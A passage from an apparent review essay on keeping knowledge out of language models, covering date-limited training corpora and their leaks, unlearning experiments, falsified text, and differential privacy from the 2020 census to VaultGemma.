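Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, made the same measurement with events from Wikipedia. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on events after it. For a description of 100 characters, that difference makes the later text about a hundred trillion times less probable. But a low figure for a later event would not prove that talkie had predicted it, since some descriptions contain only familiar words.

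Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of Talkie on modern web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than the twin on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Scanning errors probably explain part of the remaining gap. Models trained on ordinary machine-read scans of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%. The twin can't serve as the unfiltered model in a recovery fraction, because that model would have to be trained on the old and later text together.

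In another test, the team gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and asked them to write others. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. Models trained on modern text solved far more problems, though the old-text models improved slowly with size. All of the old-text models' correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. For example, given a function that shifts each letter five places forward, the old-text model talkie wrote the function that shifts it back by changing a plus sign to a minus. The team sees a hint of understanding in this. But a model that made small random changes to the examples would also succeed occasionally in 100 attempts, and talkie learned everything it knew about Python from the prompt.

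Talkie's free predictions are fluent but mostly wrong. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it predicted a 2026 in which Europe has a billion inhabitants and steamships take ten days between London and New York. It also called a second world war unlikely. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a similar failure in a small Classical Chinese model, which explained Bitcoin in flawless grammar but in terms of Zhou dynasty ritual jades.

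### Later knowledge in old books

Talkie also reproduced some facts that its training data should have excluded. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his New Deal laws, mostly with the wrong years. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so a well-informed reader might have guessed that he would become president, but nobody could have inferred the names of the laws. The model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

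Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases. They attribute the leaks to its mistakes, since it can miss modern documents with wrong dates and old books with later introductions or footnotes. The later stages of training also introduced modern influence. The team based the first practice conversations on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, but then used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

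Luo and colleagues tried to keep their own model freer of later knowledge. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. For fine-tuning, they accepted only answers whose words all came from a source passage or a short list of function words such as "the". They then asked several date-limited models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The strict scoring rule required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the looser rule required only the detail.

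| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (loose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' model | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low figures for later events are weak evidence that no later text leaked into the training data. The 1913 model recalled only about one in sixteen of the events its training data was supposed to cover, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. Talkie scored 0.0% under the strict rule, even though its developers had already found leaks and it had correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933 in a previous run of the test.

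Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks to library catalogues, which often date a periodical by the year it began. Their model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a late volume of a US series on mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which goes back to 1789.

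### A cutoff without publication dates

Digital collections of old Chinese books usually give no year. Alex Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first tried to build a corpus ending in 1840 by assigning each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Given a list of reign names up to the one current in 1840, the resulting model ranked the first character of the next reign's name as the most probable continuation. After Liu redated the books and trained a new model on 12,262 of them, that character fell to 203rd place.

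Liu then searched the new corpus for late words that the cleaning rules had not used, since searching for the rules' own words would only have confirmed that the rules had run. Liu found at least four books that were probably written after 1840. The search also found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic.

To check the model as well as the corpus, Liu measured the model's prediction error on histories compiled after the cutoff. This was divided by a modern model's error on the same passages to adjust for text that is hard for any model to predict. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, a rise of 38%. Four other modern models showed almost no rise.

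Liu trained two smaller models on corpora that differed only by 34 million characters of later text, mostly court records. The extra text, 2.7% of the corpus, cut the rise from 33% to 16%, and the two models diverged from the 1820s, when the added records begin. The measure can therefore detect when whole runs of sources are missing, but it cannot detect a few stray books, and Liu warns that none of the study's tests on the model would have revealed the ones that remained.

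### Pre-1900 models and the physics that followed

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) notes that Michael Hla attempted something close to Hassabis's test. His GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was first trained on 22 billion tokens of text nominally from before 1900. Hla trained it further on physics texts and sample answers, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the problems, each of which presents observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot bodies or radioactive decay. The model has to work out why that physics fails.

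In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not make them faster. This is puzzling if light is a wave, but Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in separate packets, or quanta.

This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation. He took the score from the point in training where it peaked, so it is probably a little high. The score also does not show whether the model proposed quanta or only recognised that the old theory had a problem, which is much easier when the prompt is built around a contradiction. General relativity is harder to rediscover, and *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* still treats the rediscovery of such theories as a possibility to be tested.

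The prompts gave the model part of the withheld knowledge. They presented the troublesome observations, which physicists in 1900 had to pick out from everything else they knew, and they included some decisive measurements of the photoelectric effect that were not made until 1902.

Rewards can also give a model withheld knowledge, because the people who design them know which theory was later accepted. Suppose one answer in a hundred describes light as coming in discrete packets and earns a reward. Training makes such answers more common until the model gives them regularly, even if it never inferred them from the evidence. Hla measured the 0.58 score at training step 385. Even a single yes-or-no reward per step could have given the model up to 385 bits of information by then, while picking the right idea out of a thousand candidates takes only 10 bits.

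The corpus was not entirely pre-1900 either. Hla acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that his standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* lists pre-1905 physics texts in the training data of the models later given the contradiction problems. Those texts may have included Max Planck's 1900 proposal that hot bodies exchange energy only in fixed amounts, which is close to the idea that light comes in packets.

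Hla also built a series of models from strictly pre-1900 text. Giving both series the same evaluation would show how much the later texts contributed, and testing each model before and after reinforcement learning would show how much the rewards contributed. *GPT-1900 Drafts* lists several models suitable for these comparisons but gives no scores. Another useful control would be to invent observations that packets of light could not explain and check whether a model still answers "packets" out of habit.

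### Telling a leak from an inference

When talkie names a New Deal law, the knowledge must have leaked into its training data, because a model can't infer an arbitrary name. With a scientific idea, it is harder to tell whether the model read it or inferred it. "Light comes in packets" is short and follows from evidence, so a model that has read it and a model that has inferred it may give the same answer.

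A search that finds no source in the corpus is only weak evidence against a leak, although finding one makes a leak very likely. Luo and colleagues have not found the passage from which their 1913 model learned about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. That leak is easy to recognize because the model could hardly have predicted the event, but a leaked law of physics could be mistaken for a discovery. Removing the suspect documents and retraining would be more convincing than a search, but researchers would first have to know which documents to suspect.

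### Removing one result from a modern model

Robert Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed starting with a modern model instead. The experimenter chooses a theorem or algorithm, T, and uses unlearning to remove it together with its "forget-closure", which includes every statement and paraphrase of T, the lemmas (intermediate results) that imply it, and longer chains of reasoning that lead to it. The model then has to derive T again using only permitted axioms and tools. A computer checks the proof or runs the program on hidden tests.

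It is hard to decide where the forget-closure should end, and the choice strongly affects how difficult the test is. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so removing every route to T would mean removing the axioms too, leaving the model nothing to derive T from. If the experimenter leaves the last lemma in place, the test may require only one step.

Yang ran no experiment, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran a partial version in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and 20 well-known algorithms. For each algorithm, they rewarded a model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave the model programming problems whose time limits required a solution as efficient as the algorithm. The model could run code and criticise its own failed attempts, and it had 128 tries at each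 algorithm.

For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without hints. The best model, Gemma-4-12B, succeeded in an average of 35% of tries without hints and 73% when the prompt explained the algorithm step by step. Gemma recovered simple ideas easily even without hints. It succeeded in 98% of tries with Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of numbers with the largest sum in a single pass. Strassen's method uses a far from obvious rearrangement to multiply small matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Gemma recovered it only when given the step-by-step explanation, in 88% of tries. Without hints, no model recovered the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method for searching text, which Yang had suggested as a test case.

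These rates could overestimate reconstruction, because unlearning may leave some of the knowledge in place and a few of the solutions may be recalled rather than reconstructed. Zhao and colleagues treat the rates as an approximate upper bound. But the rates could also be too low, because the researchers trained the models to avoid the algorithms, and a model might keep avoiding one in a programming task. Blocking the words in an algorithm's name cut recovery by 19–39% even in models that had not undergone unlearning and so still had all their knowledge. The study also left the supporting lemmas in place, so it was easier in that respect than the test Yang proposed.

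### Weak models and strong ones

If a small model trained on a clean corpus rediscovered a later result, a stronger model could probably do the same from the same text. A small model's failure is much weaker evidence that a stronger model would fail. The models in these experiments have at most 13 billion parameters, while the best current models have proved theorems that no earlier text contained.

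The amount of old text also limits how capable a date-limited model can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a bigger problem with scale. If a larger model explained the photoelectric effect, it might have reasoned better than GPT-1900, or a page of Planck's work might have leaked into its training data.

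Researchers can avoid the problem of dates by testing models in invented worlds. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws to discover, and *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* tests current models this way. Invented laws cannot leak from old documents, so researchers can use the strongest models available. However, these tests measure how well a model reasons from the evidence it is given, not how much evidence about a real withheld fact remains in its corpus.

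## Protecting a corpus with noise and differential privacy

Instead of deleting documents or ending a corpus at a certain date, a developer could keep the text and add errors, as curators of statistical databases do. The errors can go into the text or into the updates that training makes to a model's weights. Small errors give little protection if there are many chances to average them out. Likewise, when a database holds records on n people, errors well below √n in its answers protect almost nobody.

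### Falsifying the text

Suppose a corpus states in 25 places whether two companies plan to merge, and the developer wants to hide the answer. The developer independently changes each mention to state the opposite with probability 0.3. Someone who reads one mention then gets the wrong answer 30% of the time, but someone who reads all 25 can take the majority answer, which is much more likely to be right.

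Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the majority is wrong. For n independent yes-or-no outcomes, the probability that the observed share falls short of the expected share by at least t is at most exp(−2nt²). Here the expected share of true mentions is 0.7, and the majority can be wrong only if the actual share is 0.5 or lower, so t is 0.2:

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2 × n × 0.2²) = exp(−0.08n)

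The limit is e⁻², or about 0.14, for 25 mentions and e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, for 100. The true probabilities are lower, about 0.02 for 25 mentions.

The developer could falsify more of the mentions. A reader needs 58 mentions to bring the limit down to 1% if the developer falsifies 30% of them, about 920 at 45% and about 23,000 at 49%. At 50% the mentions carry no information, but deleting them would have the same effect without adding false statements to the corpus. Above 50%, a reader who knows the rate can take the minority answer.

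Facts with many possible values are even harder to hide this way. Suppose 1,000 documents name a city, and the developer replaces the name in 900 of them, each time drawing at random from 100 other cities. The true city still appears 100 times, while each of the others appears only about nine times.

A language model is trained to predict text, so it tends to reproduce the proportions of conflicting answers in its corpus. If it gives the true answer 70% of the time, a user can recover that answer by asking repeatedly and taking the most common response. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a random error. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability it assigns to all the possible solutions.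 A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. With four random errors for every correct solution, the share was 36% instead of the expected 20%. Smaller models showed no such preference in the main experiment, so the effect is modest, but nothing suggests that random errors hide the truth better from a model than from a person who counts the answers in the corpus.

### When the errors agree

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent errors. If the developer tosses the coin once and applies the result to every mention, the majority is wrong with probability 0.3 however many mentions there are. In an intermediate case, 100 mentions are copies of four sources that the developer altered before anyone copied them, so the reader has only four independent votes.

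Krestnikov also trained models on errors that followed one consistent false rule. When correct and false solutions were equally common, no model, whatever its size, preferred the correct ones. When false solutions made up 60% of the data, the models preferred them in 72% of comparisons, and when they made up 80%, in 90%. Krestnikov then replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text similarly did not favour the true version.

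A consistent lie therefore hides a fact much better than random errors do. But the developer must first find most of the mentions, which is also the hard part of redaction, and then alter whatever else implies the truth. If the minutes of the directors' meeting now name Grenoble but a train ticket and hotel bill still indicate Lyon, a reader may trust the ticket and bill, since nobody had a reason to forge them.

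In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried training on false documents. They started with the 24,453 documents on their proxy subject that they had used to build their blocklist, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite them in two ways. One version changed only advanced details, such as names and numbers, so that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced the specialist content with muddled school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten documents into the last phase of training.

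On multiple-choice questions, the false documents made filtered models slightly slower to learn the subject from later fine-tuning, but O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling improvement over filtering alone. In their other tests, the false documents often raised scores, probably because the models learned the subject's vocabulary and got better at guessing. The researchers also point out that they altered each document separately, so the falsehoods did not form a coherent set of beliefs. Krestnikov's results make this explanation plausible. However, the experiment does not test whether a model can recover the truth by majority, because the filter had already removed most of the true documents. An earlier trial by Anthropic had succeeded on a smaller scale, so better-designed documents might still work.

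### What differential privacy promises

Falsifying text gives no general guarantee, because the protection depends on how many mentions there are and what else the corpus contains. With differential privacy, one chooses a guarantee first and then calculates how much noise it requires. Dwork (2006) proposed it in *Differential Privacy* after showing that no useful database can meet the older goal of revealing nothing about a person. The new guarantee limits the extra risk a person faces by being in the database.

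McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the usual definition. A randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs:

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

For a language model, A is the whole training procedure and its output is the trained model. O could be the set of models that answer "Lyon" when asked where the directors met. D might be the corpus with one particular document and D′ the corpus without it. ε (epsilon) limits how much that document can change the probability of getting such a model. If ε is 0, the document cannot change the probability at all, and if ε is 2, the document can multiply it by at most e², or about 7.4. δ (delta) is a small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit. An algorithm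 that picked one of a million records at random and published it in full would meet the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, which is why δ has to be tiny.

The protection depends on how easy the answer is to guess. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, adding the document can raise the probability that the model answers "Lyon" from 1% to at most 7.4%, but from 50% to as much as 93%. The second limit is 93% because the definition also applies to models that do not answer "Lyon", whose probability can fall no lower than 50% divided by 7.4, or about 7%.

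The biased coin in the merger example satisfies the definition if each mention is one record. A true mention stays true with probability 0.7, and a false one becomes true with probability 0.3. The ratio is 0.7/0.3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 2.33, or about 0.85, and δ is 0, which is a strong guarantee for one mention. But all 25 mentions share the same fact, and for that fact the ratios multiply to about 1.6 billion, which is no protection.

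### The noise in the 2020 census

The largest public test of differential privacy was the 2020 census, which treated the data for one person or one housing unit as a record. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes how the Census Bureau added the noise. The algorithm counts the people and housing units in the edited census records by various characteristics, from the whole country down to single blocks, and adds random noise to each count. Some noisy counts are negative, and the counts for small areas no longer add up to those for large ones, so the algorithm then searches for a complete set of invented records that fits the noisy counts as closely as possible. The Bureau computes its tables from these records. As a matter of policy, it keeps some statistics, called invariants, exact and leaves them out of the privacy accounting.

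For the redistricting tables, the Census Bureau (2021) chose a total ε of 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. It had tried 12.2 in April 2021 and raised the figure after users asked for more accurate counts. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the formal guarantee rules out very little. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* (2024) proves that the published accounting somewhat overstates the privacy loss. For example, the state-level ε of 11.07 is really at most 10.13, but e^10.13 is still about 25,000. The main evidence that the noise protects people is still that it defeated the Bureau's own reconstruction attack.

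The noise ban of June 2026 ended this approach for future census tables. Wang reports that the ban also applies to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), census officials conceded in August that the ban will make some data impossible to publish.

### Training a model privately

Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient from a batch of examples. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, and it gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. An unusual example, such as the only document containing a certain phone number, can have a very large gradient and leave a clear trace in the model. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) describes the standard way to prevent this.

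The algorithm draws a batch at random and computes a separate gradient for every example in it. It then clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C without changing its direction. With two weights and C = 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). After clipping, no example can move the sum of the gradients by more than C.

Next, the algorithm adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed (Gaussian) noise to every number in the total. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. It then divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the weights. The noise mostly hides a direction that comes from one example, but a direction that thousands of examples share is still detectable.

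Each such step reveals a little about the examples in its batch, so a procedure called a privacy accountant keeps track of the total. The crudest method adds up the ε of every step. At 0.01 per step, 100,000 steps would give a useless total of 1,000. Better accountants track the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss, which gives a much smaller total because an unusually revealing outcome is very unlikely to occur at every step. They also take into account that each example is absent from most batches.

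The amount of noise in the total does not depend on the batch size, so a larger batch reduces the noise per example. McKenna and colleagues trained models with up to 778 million parameters to find how best to use this. For the same amount of computation, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one, and it needed much larger batches. Beyond a certain point, more computation hardly helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a higher ε.

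### The privacy unit and groups of records

A differential privacy guarantee covers one privacy unit, which the developer chooses. In a hospital database, the unit would naturally be a patient. In a corpus of web text, it is often a fixed-length sequence of text, so a long document spans several units and each copy of a document counts separately.

A fact that appears in k sequences has a weaker guarantee, because removing it means removing k units. Starting with the full corpus and removing the sequences one at a time, each removal can change a probability by a factor of e^ε. The factors multiply, so k removals can change it by e^(kε). The δ terms accumulate too, because each later factor also multiplies the earlier allowances. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, quotes the general rule that an algorithm with (ε, δ)-differential privacy for single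 records satisfies it for groups of k records with:

(kε, k × e^(kε) × δ)

The table applies this rule with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the values for a model Google released in 2025. The first row gives the original guarantee.

| Sequences containing the fact | Maximum factor | Added allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 55 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 490 million | 0.53 |
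| 11 | 3.6 billion | more than 1 |

With an allowance above 1, the rule sets no limit, because no probability can exceed 1. The factor becomes useless sooner. If a model would otherwise give a secret answer one time in a million, five sequences could raise this to about 2%, and seven could raise it to certainty.

Part of the problem is that the general rule is loose. Ganesh calculated the group guarantee for private training directly, holding δ fixed, and found that ε grew only slightly faster than k. In one of his examples, standard software based on the general rule gave an infinite ε for any group of nine or more. Even if ε grows exactly in proportion to k, though, ten sequences give ε = 20 and the same factor of 490 million. These figures are all upper limits, so a model may learn nothing from ten mentions of a fact, but the guarantee no longer rules out that it learns the fact.

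### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma*, the technical report by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), calls it the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training mixture, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a short document with seven copies, the maximum factor is therefore about 1.2 million instead of 7.4.

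Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences, or roughly four passes through the 13-trillion-token corpus. The noise multiplier was 0.61, so a single sequence's contribution to an update could be larger than the typical noise in the same direction. The privacy guarantee therefore relies heavily on choosing batches at random, since an attacker does not know which steps used a given sequence.

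The team tested memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. It found no exact matches and no near matches, defined as differing by at most 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised some of its training text. The result is good evidence that training text can't be extracted from the model, but a model can know a fact without being able to recite any source for it.

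The protection made VaultGemma considerably less capable. The table compares it with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the likely next sentence (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
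| Social common sense (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |

Compared with Gemma 3, VaultGemma lost most on trivia and least on social common sense. This is roughly what we would expect if the noise mainly removes facts that few documents mention, and common sense draws on very many documents. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe.

In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that, under the guarantee, if information about a fact occurs in a single sequence, "VaultGemma essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain information relevant to the fact, the model will generally be able to provide it.

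### How often a fact has to recur

Experiments have to determine how many sequences count as "many". In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y" and repeated each one 1 to 60 times in every pass through the training data. They trained small GPT-2 models, some pretrained and some starting from random weights, for 15 passes.

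Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 1,311, which is formally no protection, it needed either 7 or 30 appearances per pass (the paper gives both figures). At ε = 30 it needed 60. At ε = 13 and below it learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times in total. The model that started from random weights needed 30 appearances per pass at ε = 1,311 and learned none of the facts at any stricter setting.

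These thresholds come from only five facts at each frequency and do not apply to other models. VaultGemma has a much lower ε and still answers some trivia questions, because its very large batches dilute the noise and let it learn facts that many sequences share. The same ε can correspond to very different thresholds, so a developer would have to measure the threshold for each training set-up. Still, the experiment shows that noise can stop a model from learning a fact even when the fact is repeated well past the point where the formal guarantee becomes useless.

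Privately trained models also made more false statements. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. On scientific topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained before the real articles existed, scored 39.1%. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, GPT-2 27.7% and Gemma 3 51.9%.

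The researchers also fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on recent Wikipedia articles. For the articles about AI, fine-tuning without noise raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Adding noise removed most of this gain at ε = 16, where the share was 33.8%, and all of it at ε = 8, where the share was 31.6%. The automatic checker often disagreed with human annotators about individual claims, but the annotators also found less support for the private model's statements.

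A likely cause is that noise flattens the model's predictions. An ordinary model might give most of the probability to one continuation, whereas a privately trained one spreads it over more continuations, many of them wrong. A developer who wants to withhold a subject may not mind wrong answers about it, but the noise affects harmless subjects in the same way.

### When dangerous knowledge is rare enough

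Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model, but it is designed to let the model learn patterns shared by many records. This suits a medical study, which should reveal general facts about a disease but nothing about any one patient. It is much less suitable for withholding dangerous knowledge, because the model will still learn the most widely documented methods.

The guarantee is useful for information that appears in one or two sequences and can't be inferred from the rest of the corpus, such as an unpublished laboratory result or a leaked file. It could also supplement a filter. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the relevant sequences. If 50 sequences contained the secret, about one would remain, and private training with ε = 2 would limit its effect to a factor of 7.4. If 10,000 did, about 200 would remain, and their combined ε of about 400 would make the guarantee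 meaningless. A whole scientific subject is closer to the second case because many documents cover it.

A dangerous procedure may also combine common knowledge with a few rare details. Private training would let a model learn the common knowledge and might keep it from learning the rare details, but a capable model could work some of them out. The noise would also keep the model from learning equally rare facts about other subjects, such as uncommon diseases.

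A developer could try to protect a whole topic by making it the privacy unit. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) shows that with Gaussian noise, the privacy loss for a group of k records, by the paper's measure, is k² times the loss for one. That loss falls with the square of the noise, so giving the group the protection that one record had takes k times as much noise, or 1,000 times as much for a topic of 1,000 sequences. To dilute that noise to the same level, VaultGemma's batches would have to grow from about 518,000 sequences to 518 million. Drawing the batches at random changes the exact figure, and larger batches weaken the benefit of random sampling. More careful calculations help somewhat. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) protected groups of 32 records with far less noise than the usual conversion requires.

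A differential privacy guarantee for groups of 1,000 sequences would apply to every such group, whatever its subject, so the model could learn very little from any topic covered by 1,000 or fewer sequences. Deleting the dangerous sequences removes their influence completely and needs no noise, but the developer must be able to identify them. A developer who cannot identify them will also find it hard to know how large a group to protect.

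Even a guarantee for the whole topic would only limit how much the model differs from one trained without the topic's sequences, which is the filtered model. The protein experiments showed that a filtered model can still learn part of the withheld knowledge. Noise calibrated to the topic's sequences therefore doesn't limit what a model learns about the topic from the rest of the corpus.

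## What each protection can guarantee

A developer who withholds knowledge needs a limit on what a model can learn from the remaining records, and differential privacy does not provide one. Dinur and Nissim's theorems seem a natural source for such a limit because they relate the accuracy of published answers to how much of a secret someone can recover from those answers.

### Testing the database analogy

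The withheld item in a corpus corresponds to the secret bits in a database. Each retained passage that depends on that item corresponds to a noisy count returned by a query, except that no one submitted a query for it.

Some retained data fit this description well. In the "City 50337" experiment, the secret was a position on the map, and each training example gave a fairly accurate distance to it. Placing it 500 km from Paris would make many of those distances badly wrong, so the examples rule that out, just as random counts rule out a database with many wrong bits. A table with blank cells fits even better, because each published total is the exact sum of a known set of cells.

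Definitions of reconstruction made for databases fit most text badly. A withheld subject, such as a branch of virology, is not a string of known length, so nobody can say what recovering 90% of it would mean. Dinur and Nissim's attack works even if the database entries are random, but scientific facts depend on each other and on general knowledge, so a model can sometimes guess a fact that no retained passage addresses.

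The queries differ too. A database attacker knows which rows each answer covers and can ask about as many different subsets as the curator allows. Someone working from retained text can't request more of it and has to guess what each passage refers to, such as whether a complaint about the weather in Lyon concerns the directors' meeting. Because writers produced the text for their own reasons, a thousand passages may bear on one detail of the withheld item and none on another. If the whole corpus would be the same under two versions of a detail, no attacker can use it to tell which version is true.

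Accuracy is the hardest condition to apply to text. The theorems assume a limit on the errors, or at least on the share of answers that are wildly wrong. Errors in text have no known limit, and many passages repeat the same mistake, copied from one source.

A corpus is not necessarily safe because it fails to meet these conditions. The theorems show that enough accurate answers reveal a secret, but they don't rule out that fewer or less accurate answers would also reveal it. A developer can therefore use them to prove that a filter has failed, for instance when the retained tables determine a deleted figure, but not to prove that it has succeeded.

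### When there is nothing to recover

Redaction can guarantee that a model does no better than chance at guessing a randomly chosen secret. Suppose a company chooses a six-digit door code by rolling ten-sided dice, and the code never influences anything that goes into a model. The model has one chance in a million of guessing it, no matter how large the model is or how long it reasons.

To state this generally, let W be the withheld item, M the trained model, and R everything that shaped the model apart from random numbers unrelated to W. The data-processing inequality is:

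I(W; M) ≤ I(W; R)

Here I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty. The inequality holds because anyone who had R could run the same training and question the resulting model, so the model cannot support a better guess than R does.

The formal proof counts the information that R and M together give about W in two ways:

I(W; R) + I(W; M | R) = I(W; M) + I(W; R | M)

Once R is known, the model adds only unrelated random numbers, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. If W is statistically independent of R, then I(W; R) is zero and the model contains no information about W.

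This guarantee covers passwords, private keys and other random strings, provided that the filter caught every copy. It also holds for models that nobody has built yet, which no experiment on a filtered model can show. But the gaps that a filter leaves may depend on W. Besides the retained documents, R has to include any answers from an older model trained on the whole corpus, any rewards from people who know the withheld fact, and the choice of the best of ten models by their scores on a test of the withheld subject.

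Interesting facts are also rarely independent of each other. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, recall a recruiting model that favoured men because its training data came mostly from men. Removing explicit mentions of gender did not help, since other entries, such as the name of an all-women college, still indicated it. Their method changes what a system releases so that the release has little mutual information with the unwanted attribute but remains useful. They prove that small enough mutual information gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. For some measures of usefulness, they also derive the best possible release that is fully independent of the attribute.

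Their guarantee suits an attribute that varies across many records, such as each applicant's gender, because one can estimate from the records how it relates to everything else. A withheld scientific fact has only one value, so there are no data on how the corpus would differ if the fact were different. Its mutual information with the corpus therefore depends on assumptions about what else might have been true.

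### When some uncertainty remains

If the retained data give some information about the withheld item, Fano's inequality limits how often a guess can be right. The limit depends on conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the item that remains after seeing the data.

Take 16 equally likely candidates, which makes 4 bits of uncertainty, and suppose that the retained data reduce this to 3 bits. Someone now makes a guess. It takes at most 1 bit to settle whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, it takes at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, to settle which of the other candidates is correct. Writing H for the remaining uncertainty, N for the number of candidates and P for the error rate gives:

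H ≤ 1 + P × log₂(N − 1)

With H = 3 and N = 16, P must be at least 2/3.9, or about 0.51, so any model will guess wrong at least half of the time, whatever method it uses.

With 16 equally likely candidates, a guess made without the retained data is right 6% of the time. Even one bit of information from the data can raise that to 49%, if the data always make one candidate 49% likely and divide the remaining probability equally among the others. The increase is much smaller if the bit only reveals which half of the list contains the answer, since a guess is then right one time in eight. If a complete copy of the answer survives in a quarter of cases and the data otherwise reveal nothing, the success rate is about 30%. An attacker who can test several candidates will do better in all three cases.

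To use Fano's inequality, a developer has to know that at least 3 bits of uncertainty about the withheld answer remain. Tests of models cannot establish this, because they only give an upper limit on the uncertainty. If a filtered model's predictions of the answer have an average error of 3 bits, then at most 3 bits remain, and a better model trained on the same data might bring the error down to 1 bit. At 1 bit, the formula allows an error rate of zero. To show that enough uncertainty remains, the developer needs an argument about where the withheld item came from, such as the dice that produced the door code.

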